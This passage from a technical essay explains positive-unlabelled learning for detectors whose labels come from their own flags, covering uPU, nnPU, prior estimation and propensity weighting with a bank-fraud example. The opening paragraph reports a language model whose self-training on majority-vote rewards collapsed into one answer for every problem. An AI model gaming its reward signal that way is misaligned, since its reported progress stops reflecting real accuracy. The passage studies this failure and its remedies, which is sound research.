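*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rise and fall in the accuracy of a language model learning mathematics. The model answered each problem 32 times, and training rewarded the answers that matched the majority. On one set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy at first rose almost as fast as it did when training used the correct answers. It began to fall after 400 to 600 training steps, and eventually the model gave nearly the same final answer to every problem. This maximised agreement among its answers, much as a detector that flags nothing agrees perfectly with its predecessor.

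The cause here was the reward for agreement, not a fading signal like the one Wu and colleagues describe. But the remedies are relevant to detectors. When the researchers took all the majority answers from the original model and never updated them, training remained stable and accuracy was about as high as the updated version's best. Stopping early also worked, and correct answers to just 1% of the problems were enough to find when accuracy peaked.

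Old labels for a mathematical problem do not go out of date, because its right answer never changes, but the samples a detector sees do change. In the example with a single moving feature, a labelling model fixed at a threshold of 4 would label every positive benign by the third week. The fixed jailbreak detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, so its labels would have deteriorated too. A fixed labelling model therefore suits a stable population. An updated one can follow slow drift, but it risks passing on its mistakes.

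Many of the systems that worked update the labelling model but keep the original human labels in every round of training, so a detector that flagged everything or nothing would contradict part of its own training data. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi tested how much this helps by removing the original data from ADAPT after the first round. On Drebin, this lowered the F1 score by less than 2 points over the first year. On APIGraph, ADAPT without the original data was still slightly ahead of the never-retrained model after 18 months, but its F1 score averaged 61% over a longer period. The never-retrained model averaged 66.5% over the full test.

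## Positive-unlabelled learning when missed positives are a random sample

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning treats unflagged samples as unlabelled instead of benign. Bekker and Davis point out that a sample can lack a label either because it is negative or because it is positive and the labelling process did not select it. The simplest PU methods estimate how many positives the unlabelled samples contain and correct the training for them as a group, without trying to work out which reason applies to each sample.

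The methods in this section assume that the labelled positives are "selected completely at random" (SCAR), so the hidden positives look the same on average as the labelled ones. That doesn't hold for a detector's own misses, so the example here is the bank whose clerk loses one fraud report in five at random. Of the bank's 100,000 payments, 1,000 are fraudulent. The clerk has kept 800 of the reports, which leaves 99,200 unlabelled payments, 200 of them fraudulent.

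In this example the class prior π is 1% and the labelling propensity c is 0.8. The bank knows neither number, but it can see that 0.8% of its payments have a fraud label. That share equals c × π, so the bank can use an estimate of either number to estimate the other.

### Dividing the scores by c

A model trained to separate labelled payments from unlabelled ones learns the score g(x) = c · η(x), where η(x) is the true probability of fraud and c is the probability that a fraud is labelled. Dividing the score by c recovers η(x). Elkan and Noto (2008) proved this in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* and proposed a way to estimate c. The bank keeps some labelled frauds out of training, scores them with the finished model and averages their scores.

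Elkan and Noto's proof that the average equals c assumes that every labelled positive is so typical of fraud that η(x) = 1, which makes its score exactly c. If some frauds look like honest payments, the average is c times the mean of η(x) among frauds, which is too low. If that mean is 0.7, the bank estimates c as 0.56 instead of 0.8 and concludes that it has about 1,430 frauds instead of 1,000. A payment with a 60% chance of being fraudulent has a raw score of 0.48, which the bank divides by 0.56 to get an estimated probability of 0.86.

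Elkan and Noto also considered using the highest score in the held-out data. This needs only one clear-cut positive, but it depends on a single sample, so they preferred the average. In their illustration, they drew 500 positives and 1,000 negatives from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions and labelled 20% of the positives. The average over 20 held-out positives was 0.1928, compared with the true value of 0.2.

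Their second method changes the training data instead of the scores. It puts each unlabelled sample into training twice, once as a positive with weight w(x) and once as a negative with weight 1 − w(x), where

w(x) = (1 − c)/c × g(x)/(1 − g(x))

This weight is the probability that a sample is positive given that it has no label. At the clerk's bank, a payment with g(x) = 0.4 has an even chance of being fraudulent before anyone looks at its label. The missing label makes fraud less likely and lowers the probability to w(x) = 0.17, so the payment counts as one sixth of a fraud and five sixths of an honest payment.

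Elkan and Noto tested both methods on protein records, after finding by hand the 348 positives among the 4,906 unlabelled records. Both methods did better than the most successful earlier approach, a support vector machine that penalised errors on labelled and unlabelled records differently.

### A training penalty without known negatives

Many later methods correct the penalty that training minimises. The quantity to minimise is the risk, which is the average penalty over the whole population. Write loss(+) for a sample's penalty if its label is positive and loss(−) for its penalty if its label is negative. With E_P for the average over positives and E_N for the average over benign samples, the risk is

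R = π · E_P[loss(+)] + (1 − π) · E_N[loss(−)]

The bank can't calculate the second term, because it has no payments that it knows to be honest. But it can calculate E_U[loss(−)], the average penalty over the whole population if every payment had a benign label. The population consists of positives and benign samples, so

E_U[loss(−)] = π · E_P[loss(−)] + (1 − π) · E_N[loss(−)]

Rearranging this and substituting it into the risk gives a formula with no known negatives in it:

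R = π · E_P[loss(+)] + E_U[loss(−)] − π · E_P[loss(−)]

The first term rewards high scores for known positives. The second rewards low scores for everything, including the hidden positives. The third subtracts the part of the second term that comes from positives. The method needs SCAR because the bank calculates E_P from labelled frauds only, and these must resemble the hidden ones.

Suppose the bank draws a fresh random sample of all its payments as unlabelled data, so that 1% of it is fraudulent. A good detector scores frauds at 0.95 and honest payments at 0.01. Under the log loss, the penalty is 3.0 for a fraud labelled benign and 0.01 for an honest payment. The second term, the average penalty when the whole sample is labelled benign, is 0.01 × 3.0 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.04. Subtracting 0.01 × 3.0 for the frauds leaves about 0.01, which is what the honest payments contribute.

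Marthinus du Plessis, Gang Niu and Masashi Sugiyama published this general form in 2015. The method is usually called uPU, for "unbiased PU", because the estimate is right on average for any fixed classifier.

With enough unlabelled data, this approach may even do better than ordinary training on known negatives. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite a proof that its error has the tighter upper bound when

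π/√n_P + 1/√n_U < (1 − π)/√n_N

where n_P, n_U and n_N are the numbers of labelled positives, unlabelled samples and known negatives. With 800 labelled frauds, 100,000 unlabelled payments and π = 0.01, this holds until the bank has about 79,000 payments that it knows to be honest. The result makes sense, since 99% of the unlabelled payments are honest anyway. But it compares guarantees, not actual errors, and it assumes a model that is not too flexible.

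### Why flexible networks break the formula

The last two terms of the formula together estimate the benign samples' share of the risk, which cannot be negative. A flexible network can nevertheless drive the estimate below zero. The labelled frauds and the frauds in the unlabelled sample are different payments, and a network with enough parameters can memorise which is which. It can then score the labelled frauds at 0.95 and everything in the unlabelled sample at about 0.02, hidden frauds included. The average unlabelled penalty is now 0.02, and the last two terms come to

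0.02 − 0.01 × 3.0 = −0.01

The formula subtracts a penalty that the network no longer incurs for hidden frauds. Training can then lower the estimated risk further by raising the labelled frauds' scores. If these rise from 0.95 to 0.999, the labelled frauds' penalty as benign samples rises from 3.0 to 6.9 and the estimated risk falls to −0.05. Under the log loss the estimate has no lower limit, so it can keep falling while the network learns nothing useful about new payments.

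Kiryo and colleagues replace any negative value with zero:

R = π · E_P[loss(+)] + max{0, E_U[loss(−)] − π · E_P[loss(−)]}

In the example, −0.01 becomes 0, so the network gains nothing by pushing the difference lower. Kiryo and colleagues' training algorithm also processes the data in small batches, and when the difference for a batch falls below zero, or below a chosen tolerance, it adjusts the network to raise the difference again. The method is called nnPU, for "non-negative PU". Its estimate is slightly too high on average, because it raises negative values to zero and never lowers any. For a fixed classifier whose benign penalty is above zero, they prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

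They illustrated the problem with handwritten digits, treating even digits as positive. The training data contained 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. With uPU, the training risk kept falling and went negative, but the test risk did not fall, and it ended higher than that of a network trained in the ordinary way on 100 even and 50 odd digits. The network trained with nnPU ended with the lowest test risk of the three.

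### What makes the class prior identifiable

Both formulas contain π, which the bank doesn't know and, in general, can't determine from labelled frauds and unlabelled payments alone, however many it has. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Suppose someone claims that only 500 of the 1,000 frauds are fraudulent and that the other 500 are honest payments that look exactly like fraud. This claim fits the labelled frauds and the unlabelled payments as well as the truth does, and only known honest payments could refute it.

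Researchers usually assume irreducibility, which means that the benign samples don't include a group that looks just like the positives. Garg and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that a classifier gives a reasonable share of the positives higher scores than any benign sample. At a bank, this would require some kinds of payment to be always fraudulent.

Their method, Best Bin Estimation, starts with a classifier trained to separate labelled positives from unlabelled samples. It scores held-out samples of both sorts and, for each possible threshold, divides the share of unlabelled samples above the threshold by the share of positives above it. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), which uses the method on medical data, sets out why this ratio is informative:

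ratio = π + (1 − π) × (share of benign samples above the threshold) / (share of positives above it)

The ratio is never below π, and it equals π where no benign samples remain. Ignoring chance variation, the lowest ratio is therefore the best estimate of π. The calculation might look like this at the clerk's bank, again with unlabelled data from the whole population.

| Threshold | Frauds above it | Honest payments above it | All payments above it | Ratio |
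|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 10% | 10.85% | 11.4% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.5% | 1.295% | 1.62% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.02% | 0.42% | 1.05% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 0% | 0.05% | 1.00% |

The bank can't see the third column and doesn't need it. The strictest threshold gives the right answer here only because the table contains exact shares. With 10,000 held-out payments, about five would score above 0.99, and the count could easily be two or nine by chance. Garg and colleagues therefore add a safety margin to each ratio, with a larger margin when fewer positives score above the threshold. They pick the threshold where the ratio plus the margin is smallest, then report that threshold's ratio without the margin.

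This rule is too cautious for rare positives. With 800 held-out frauds, 100,000 held-out payments and a confidence level of 90%, the margin is about 7 percentage points at a threshold of 0.5 and 13 at 0.9. Both margins are much larger than the fraud rate the bank wants to measure. Of the four thresholds, the rule selects 0.5, and the bank estimates that 1.62% of its payments are fraudulent, which is more than 60% too high.

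Garg and colleagues' main tests used unlabelled data that was half positive, where such margins matter less. On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, with a standard image network, their estimate of the positive share was off by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for Elkan and Noto's. On film reviews, the errors were 1 and 12 points. Garg and colleagues also tried alternating between estimating the share and retraining the classifier. After each estimate, they excluded that share of the unlabelled samples, taking the highest-scoring ones, from the next training pass. This reduced the error on the photographs to 3 points. With a simpler network poorly suited to images, however, the alternating version was off by 22 points.

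### What a wrong class prior does

With the log loss and unlimited data, the effect of a wrong prior is easy to calculate. If the operator enters π′ when the truth is π, the score that minimises the risk is

(π′/π) · η(x)

wherever this is below 1, and training pushes the score towards 1 everywhere else. So a wrong prior multiplies the scores by a constant, much as a wrong c does in Elkan and Noto's method. An operator who enters 1.62% instead of 1% and keeps the threshold at 0.5 will flag every payment with more than about a 31% chance of being fraudulent. One who enters 0.5% will give a payment with a 90% chance a score of 0.45 and let it through.

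An error of this kind does little harm to the ranking, unless the prior is so high that many scores reach 1. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) tested its own PU method with priors between a quarter and four times the true value, with only a quarter of the positives labelled. The method performed best with the correct prior and generally held up well, with the largest losses when the prior was much too low. But the paper measured performance by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on the ranking. An operator with a fixed threshold could have seen much larger changes.

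### Putting the found positives back

The derivation of the risk formula takes E_U over the whole population, but the clerk's bank has removed the 800 labelled frauds from its unlabelled payments. Only 0.2% of the remaining 99,200 payments are fraudulent, compared with 1% of the whole population.

There are two ways to collect PU data. In the two-sample setting, the positives and the unlabelled samples come from separate sources. For example, a bank might get its known frauds from an industry database and draw its unlabelled payments at random from its own records. In the one-sample setting, both come from a single data set, and the unlabelled samples are what remains after the labelled positives are removed. Detector logs are normally one-sample data. uPU and nnPU are designed for the two-sample setting, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of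 Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that researchers often tested them on one-sample data without adjustment.

On the clerk's one-sample data, the risk formula subtracts the penalty for a full share π of positives, although the bank has removed most of them. For the good detector that scores frauds at 0.95 and honest payments at 0.01, the average penalty over the remaining payments is 0.016, and subtracting 0.03 gives −0.014. Training with nnPU would then treat this detector as overfitted, although it has not memorised anything, and adjust it in a direction that makes it worse.

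When the formula does have a minimum, the scores are too high. By the same calculation as for a wrong prior, a payment with a 50% chance of being fraudulent would score 0.83, so the bank would flag too many payments.

Wang and colleagues give a corrected formula, in which E_R is the average over the unlabelled samples that remain:

R = π · E_P[loss(+) − (1 − c) · loss(−)] + (1 − cπ) · E_R[loss(−)]

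It subtracts only the penalty for the positives that are still hidden, a share (1 − c)π of the population. For the good detector, the terms for benign samples are 0.992 × 0.016 − 0.2 × 0.01 × 3.0, which gives 0.01, the correct value. Adding the labelled positives back to the unlabelled set when calculating E_U gives the same result without changing the formula. The labelled positives then count twice in training, once as positives and once as members of the population.

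The mismatch grows with c, so without the correction, more labels can make a detector worse. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of labelled positives in two collections of photographs, the accuracy of uncorrected two-sample methods fell.

### Choosing a model without known negatives

An operator also has to choose between models, training settings and stopping points, which normally requires a validation set with correct labels for both classes. Wang and colleagues point out that many published PU methods relied on such a set, although a team with known negatives could have used them for training. They recommend two measures that need only positive and unlabelled validation data.

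Proxy accuracy is 2π times the recall on labelled positives, plus the share of the whole population that the model does not flag. Subtracting π gives the ordinary accuracy. Take a detector at the clerk's bank with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It flags 80% of the held-out labelled frauds and leaves 98.705% of all payments unflagged, so its accuracy is

2 × 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.98705 − 0.01 = 99.3%

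This is correct even though nobody has identified any honest payments. But a detector that flags nothing would be 99.0% accurate, so precision is more informative. We can calculate it from the same figures. True positives make up 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8% of all payments and flagged payments make up 1.295%, so 62% of the flags are correct.

The other measure, proxy AUC, treats the unlabelled validation samples as negatives and calculates the chance that a labelled positive outranks one of them. The result is too low because some of the unlabelled samples are themselves positive, and a labelled positive outranks those only half the time on average. If half of the unlabelled samples are positive, a model with a true AUC of 94% has a proxy AUC of 72%. The same formula relates proxy AUC to true AUC for every model, so with enough data the model with the highest proxy AUC also has the highest true AUC.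 This measure does not require the class prior.

Neither proxy AUC nor proxy accuracy is a safe substitute for the other. AUC ignores the threshold, and choosing by it sometimes produced a model that ranked examples well but classified them too poorly to be useful. On one task, the version of a method called P3MIX-E with the best proxy AUC had a true AUC of 93% but classified only half of the images correctly, no better than guessing. Choosing by proxy accuracy can also fail. Holistic-PU, which uses trends in a model's predictions during training, had an accuracy of 82% on the same task when Wang and colleagues chose its settings with true labels, but 50% when they used proxy accuracy. Most other methods lost only a point or two.

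### Which methods win

Wang and colleagues compared 17 PU methods on two collections of photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNette) and two smaller data sets of handwritten digits and letters. They labelled positives at random, as SCAR requires, and used the same networks and procedure for choosing settings for every method. They divided the classes in each photograph collection into positive and negative in two ways. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the models with the highest proxy accuracy. About half of the test images are positive.

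| Method | CIFAR-10, first division | CIFAR-10, second division | ImageNette, first division | ImageNette, second division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uPU | 80.2 | 66.2 | 71.1 | 60.4 |
| uPU, positives put back | 85.9 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| nnPU | 82.0 | 74.3 | 75.6 | 69.8 |
| nnPU, positives put back | 85.5 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 74.4 |
| CVIR | 85.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 76.6 |
| Dist-PU, positives put back | 87.1 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 60.4 |
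| Best of all methods | 87.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 76.6 |

CVIR is the part of Garg and colleagues' method that leaves the highest-scoring unlabelled samples out of training. Dist-PU pushes the share of samples that the model classifies as positive towards the class prior. A different method came first on each of the four tasks. Dist-PU was best on one task but did badly on the last, while CVIR was never more than 2 points behind the best method. An operator who can test only one method could reasonably start with CVIR or with corrected nnPU, which was within 3 points of the best on every task.

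Putting the positives back raised uPU's accuracy by 4 to 12 points, more than most of the differences between the better methods. A researcher who omitted this step could easily mistake the mismatch for a weakness of the method. Garg and colleagues reported that CVIR beat nnPU by 5 points on CIFAR-10 photographs in experiments with separately drawn samples and untuned settings. On Wang and colleagues' first CIFAR-10 task, CVIR and nnPU were level once nnPU had the correction.

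The correction did not always help. It lowered Dist-PU's accuracy on two of the four tasks and reduced nnPU's AUC by 0.4 to 2.7 points on all four. The theory does not predict a better ranking, since the mismatch mainly inflates the scores. An operator who only needs to rank samples may gain nothing from the correction.

In *PU-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of 18 methods on eight data sets, with 2,880 evaluations. They varied how they drew the samples, what share of the positives they labelled and how biased the selection was, and found trade-offs between the methods' performance and the computation they needed. According to Wang and colleagues, however, this benchmark assumes a validation set with true labels and does not correct for the missing positives in one-sample data.

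An operator seldom knows what share of the positives is labelled, so it is worth testing a method at several shares. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (2022), a review of how researchers test these methods, recommends this, and its accompanying data sets have between 5% and 95% of the positives hidden.

Even good PU methods can perform much worse than training on complete labels. In *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2025) report a gap of 14.26% on CIFAR-100, a harder collection of photographs. They attribute it mainly to the difficulty of learning useful features from unreliable labels.

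### When positives are rare

We can learn little about fraud or malware from benchmarks in which half the samples are positive. Zavitsanos and Paliouras used 14 tabular data sets in which 1% to 14% of the samples were positive. They hid some of the positives at random and trained XGBoost with several PU formulas. The table shows the average PR-AUC. A random ranking would score about 0.06, the average share of positives.

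| Method | 25% of positives labelled | 50% labelled | 75% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unlabelled samples treated as negative | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| XGBoost with uPU | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost with nnPU | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| XGBoost with the focused estimator | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| PU Hellinger random forest | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| XGBoost with all labels correct | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

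Zavitsanos and Paliouras's own method, the focused estimator, is nnPU with its penalty replaced by the focal loss. The focal loss multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)³, where p is the probability that the model gives to the sample's label. The multiplier is 0.001 when p is 0.9 and 0.73 when p is 0.1, so training concentrates on positives that are hard to recognise instead of on the thousands of easy negatives. However, the resulting scores are no longer reliable probabilities.

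The PU Hellinger random forest is an earlier method that, like XGBoost, combines many decision trees. It chooses each split by a measure insensitive to how rare the positives are, and uses the SCAR assumption to estimate how many positives each branch contains. It did slightly better than the focused estimator when half or more of the positives had labels, but the differences were not statistically significant.

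Under SCAR, treating unlabelled samples as negative should in theory leave the ranking intact, but PR-AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.42 with only a quarter of the positives hidden. The theory assumes unlimited data, and these data sets are small. The one with the rarest positives has 5,000 samples, of which 50 are positive, and about 35 of those are in the training set. When only a quarter of those are labelled, the model has about nine positives to learn from, and a flexible model can fit the 26 hidden ones as negatives. Small samples may not explain the whole loss, but an operator with few positives should not rely on the ranking staying intact.

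The choice of classifier mattered even more than the choice of formula. When Zavitsanos and Paliouras used nnPU with a five-layer neural network instead of XGBoost, its PR-AUC was 0.12 or 0.13, whatever the share of labelled positives. This was worse than XGBoost with no PU correction. They did not tune any of the models, which may have hurt the neural networks most.

They also tested the focused estimator on detecting misstatements in company accounts, where positives are hidden for practical reasons. The data cover 47,086 annual reports by American companies, about 1% of them misstated. For each test year from 2003 to 2014, they trained on the previous three years and labelled a report as misstated only if the misstatement had come to light by the test year. This left about 40% of the misstated training reports unlabelled.

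They measured success by R-precision. If a year has 50 misstated reports, this is the share of the 50 highest-scoring reports that are misstated. The best earlier neural network, which treated unlabelled reports as correct, achieved 17.6%. With the focused estimator, the same network achieved 19.1% and XGBoost achieved 20.0%. The Hellinger forest, using its own method, achieved 18.2%. These gains are much smaller than those in the table of 14 data sets, and the researchers give no margins of error.

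The labelled misstatements were also not a random sample. For the 2003 test, 80% of the misstatements from 2000 had been discovered, but only 50% of those from 2002. Misstatements are also harder to discover if somebody has hidden them deliberately or if they closely resemble normal accounts.

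## Positive-unlabelled learning when the detector decides which positives are found

If a clerk loses fraud reports at random, the remaining reports are a fair sample of the bank's frauds. A detector that misses 200 of 1,000 frauds leaves a biased sample, because the 800 it finds all score above its threshold and the 200 it misses all score below. Bekker and Davis show that, in general, samples with features x are e(x)/c times as common among labelled positives as among all positives, where e(x) is the probability that a positive with features x is labelled and c is the fraction of all positives that are labelled. This ratio is 1 everywhere for the clerk, but for the detector it is 1/0.8 = 1.25 above the threshold and 0 below it.

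Both banks hold 800 labelled frauds and 99,200 other payments, so nothing in the totals warns an operator that SCAR fails.

### Estimates that find no missed positives

Elkan and Noto's method estimates c as the average score of held-out labelled positives. In the checked-flag loop, these positives all come from above the old threshold, where a well-fitted model scores each sample at its true probability η(x). If nearly everything there is fraudulent, the average is close to 1, say 0.98. The bank divides its scores by 0.98, which barely changes them and leaves the missed frauds at 0. It then estimates that it has 816 frauds, when it actually has 1,000.

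The running example's detector is less precise, since only 800 of its 1,295 flagged payments are fraudulent. If the frauds are spread evenly among them, every flagged payment scores 0.62 and the estimate of c is also 0.62. The bank then wrongly concludes that it has 1,295 frauds, counting as hidden frauds the 495 false alarms that investigators have already cleared. Elkan and Noto's weighting formula gives each of these false alarms a weight of 1 as a fraud and each of the 200 frauds the detector missed a weight of 0.

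Estimates of the class prior fail in a similar way. Best Bin Estimation divides the share of all payments above a score threshold by the share of labelled frauds above it. Suppose the missed frauds look nothing like the found ones, and the only payments scoring above 0.99 are 5% of the found frauds. Found frauds are 0.8% of all payments, so 0.04% of payments score above 0.99, and the estimate is 0.04% / 5% = 0.8%. The true prior is 1%, but the estimate includes only the kind of fraud that the detector finds. Dividing the share of labelled payments, 0.8%, by this estimate gives c = 1. An operator who tried both methods on a precise detector would conclude from each that almost no fraud was missed.

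Knowing the true prior from another source does not solve the problem. If the bank enters π = 1% in the risk formula for PU learning, the best-fitting score is η(x)/0.8 above the old threshold and still 0 below it. A payment above the threshold with a 40% chance of being fraudulent now scores 0.5, so the bank gets more false alarms among the payments it already checks and still misses the frauds below the threshold.

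### Weighting each found positive by its propensity

The natural fix is to let the labelling propensity, e(x), depend on a sample's features. Bekker and Davis (2018) proposed this assumption, now called SAR, in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) then showed how to train a classifier when e(x) is known, in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*.

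Their reasoning is that a labelled positive with propensity e stands for 1/e positives on average, of which 1/e − 1 have no label. Those unlabelled ones are already in the data, where training counts them as benign, so the method has to cancel them out. A labelled positive therefore contributes

(1/e) · loss(+) + (1 − 1/e) · loss(−)

to the risk, and an unlabelled sample contributes loss(−).

If ten of 20 payments with the same features are fraudulent, e = 0.5, and the bank has found five of the frauds, then each found fraud gets a weight of 2 as fraud and −1 as benign.

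| Payments | Number | Total weight as fraud | Total weight as benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled frauds | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Unlabelled payments | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The totals match those from the correct labels, although nobody has identified which unlabelled payments are fraudulent. By chance, there would usually be four or six labels instead of five, but the weights are right on average.

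The variation matters more as e falls. At e = 0.02, one labelled fraud counts 50 times as fraud and −49 times as benign, so a single chance discovery can change the model substantially. At e = 0, the weight 1/e is undefined, and there are no labelled frauds to apply it to, so the unlabelled payments all keep their full weight as benign.

Entering a small number in place of a zero propensity avoids the division by zero but still leaves those positives counted as benign. If the true propensity is e and the operator enters ê, each positive counts on average as e/ê positive samples and 1 − e/ê benign samples. With e = 0.5 and ê = 0.25, each positive counts as 2 positive samples and −1 benign samples, so the model overestimates how common positives are. With e = 0, each positive counts as 0 positive samples and 1 benign sample, whatever the operator enters.

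Operators seldom know the propensity e(x). Bekker and colleagues point out that without restrictions on the propensity, the data cannot show whether samples of some kind lack labels because few are positive or because the labelling process seldom finds the positives. They therefore assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features that the classifier uses. This is realistic if the people or programs that chose the labelled samples did not have the other features, perhaps because those were collected later.

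Their method, SAR-EM, fits a classifier f and a propensity model e together. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing labels and refitting the models to the estimates. The estimated probability that an unlabelled sample is positive is

f(1 − e) / (1 − fe)

This is Elkan and Noto's weight w(x) with e in place of the constant c, and SAR-EM uses it in the same way to refit the classifier. SAR-EM also trains the propensity model to predict which samples have labels, weighting each sample by its probability of being positive.

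SAR-EM starts from a classifier trained with every unlabelled sample treated as negative. If that classifier is flexible enough to score a never-flagged region 0, the formula also gives 0, and later rounds cannot raise it. More generally, *Recovering The Propensity Score From Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (2022) notes that no earlier method guaranteed that the data determined the propensity uniquely. It offers two sets of assumptions under which the data do.

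### Two worlds with the same data

No algorithm can overcome this without further assumptions or data. Suppose 500 of the bank's payments resemble the thief's purchase that scored 0.41, and the detector has never flagged any such payment.

In one world, all 500 payments are honest, and the detector finds all 800 of the bank's frauds. In another, 200 of the 500 (40%) are fraudulent, so the bank has 1,000 frauds and the detector finds 80% of them. The payments have the same amounts, times and merchants in both worlds, and only the intentions of 200 buyers differ.

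The bank's records are identical in both worlds and contain the features of 100,000 payments, 800 "fraudulent" labels, 495 "genuine" labels from investigators and 98,705 empty fields. The chance that a payment in the region has a fraud label is e(x) · η(x), which is 0 in both worlds (0 × 0 in one and 0 × 0.4 in the other).

A learning method computes its answer from the records, which are identical in both worlds, so it must give the same answer in both. An estimate that 0% of the region is fraudulent would be 40 percentage points too low in the second world. An estimate of 20% would be off by 20 points in both, and no estimate has a smaller worst-case error. The same limit applies to a bank with a hundred million payments, because the extra records would also be identical.

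The argument applies only where no true label ever arrives. A single chargeback on those 500 purchases would rule out the first world, and so would finding a fraud in a random check of a few of them.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain why to expect such regions. Standard corrections for biased samples assume that every case has some chance of getting a label. But when a decision determines which cases get labelled, and that decision rests on a prediction of the label, the cases that look easiest never get one. For example, some defendants in New Hampshire are ineligible for bail, so there is no data on how they would have behaved if released. A model can score such cases only by extrapolating from others.

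### Assumptions that link missed positives to found ones

An operator cannot choose between the two worlds from the records alone. One option is to assume that missed positives share some recognisable trait with found ones.

Suppose the old detector used only the amount and the merchant, and the new one also uses the delivery address. The fraudulent purchases the bank found were often sent to addresses the cardholder had never used. If the bank assumes that an unfamiliar address is equally suspicious for small and large payments, it can apply what it learned from the large payments it checked to the small ones it did not. Some of the 500 purchases may then look fraudulent. The assumption could be wrong, because people often send small gifts to new addresses, and the bank cannot test it with its own records.

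Another common assumption, which Bekker and Davis call the probabilistic gap, is that e(x) rises steadily with the true probability of being positive. This would keep the ranking correct, but the assumption fails below a detector's threshold, where e(x) is zero.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose the opposite kind of assumption, that decisions can be trusted where experts are consistent. They studied calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff learn whether a child is later placed outside the home only if they investigate the call. The method predicts how likely staff are to investigate each call and adds those with a chance below 5% to the training data as negatives.

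In the hotline data, this made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because few cases fell below 5%. It helped in a second test with partly artificial labels, but De-Arteaga and colleagues had built those labels so that every case the staff passed over really was negative. The test therefore shows what an operator gains if the experts are right, but not whether they are. Trusting a detector's consistent decisions means accepting the assumed negatives, which is reasonable only if independent evidence shows that the detector seldom errs on them.

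### Investigators and detectors with different habits

When several people decide which cases get labelled, a case that one of them passes over might have been labelled if it had gone to another. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out how much can be learned from these differences between decision-makers when cases are assigned to them at random, as in some courts.

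Suppose three investigators at the bank each receive a random third of the payments of one kind and choose which to check. The columns for payments checked and fraud confirmed both show shares of all the payments an investigator receives.

| Investigator | Payments checked | Fraud confirmed | Possible share of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 16% | 16% to 96% |
| B | 60% | 32% | 32% to 72% |
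| C | 70% | 15% | 15% to 45% |

The lowest possible share assumes that all the unchecked payments are honest, and the highest that all of them are fraudulent. Because the assignment is random, the true share is the same for all three investigators, so it must lie where their three ranges overlap, between 32% and 45%. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can narrow this range further without more assumptions.

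The differences between investigators give an exact answer under a stronger assumption, that the extra payments one investigator checks are representative of all these payments. B checks 40 percentage points more of the payments than A and confirms 16 points more fraud, so the share of fraud would be 16/40 = 40%. If investigators act on clues that are missing from the data, this estimate can be badly wrong. The assumption cannot hold for B and C, because C checks 10 points more than B but confirms 17 points less fraud, which would make the share −170%.

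The paper also trains classifiers to do as well as possible in the worst case that the ranges allow. If l and u are the lower and upper limits for a sample, the method gives it the weight

max(2u − 1, 0) + min(2l − 1, 0)

and trains on it as positive if the weight is above zero and as negative if it is below. A range of 32% to 45% gives −0.36, which is moderate evidence for a benign label. A range of 32% to 72% gives only 0.08. If no investigator ever checks a kind of payment, the range is 0% to 100% and the weight is zero, so those payments have no influence on training.

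Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,459 home loans with known repayment records. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned applications to them at random and hid the outcomes of those they rejected. Their methods did better than training on accepted applicants alone, and the advantage grew as the officers relied more on information missing from the data. Weighting the accepted applicants by propensity, calculated from the recorded features, hardly helped. The method based on ranges did better than the exact method even when the latter's assumption held, perhaps because estimating a ratio of small differences is unreliable. However, the simulated officers gave every applicant some chance of a loan, which most lending rules do not.

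A bank could get similar information by randomly assigning payments to two different detectors and investigating the payments that either one flags. This would help with the kinds of payment that only one detector flags, but the kinds that neither flags would be as uncertain as before.

### Tests that doctors order for some similar patients and not others

Similar cases can also get different labels by accident. If two patients have the same symptoms but only one gets a blood test, that patient's result is evidence about both. Chang and Wiens designed their method, Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM), for hospital records in which untested patients count as healthy.

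DCEM begins by training a model of illness on the tested patients alone. A separate model learns the probability t that a patient with given features, from a given group, gets a test. The method then repeats two steps until the results settle:

1. Tested patients keep their results. Each untested patient gets the illness model's current prediction, q, as a provisional label.
2. The illness model retrains on these labels with an additional penalty. For an untested patient to whom the model gives a new score p, this penalty is −q · log(1 − pt).

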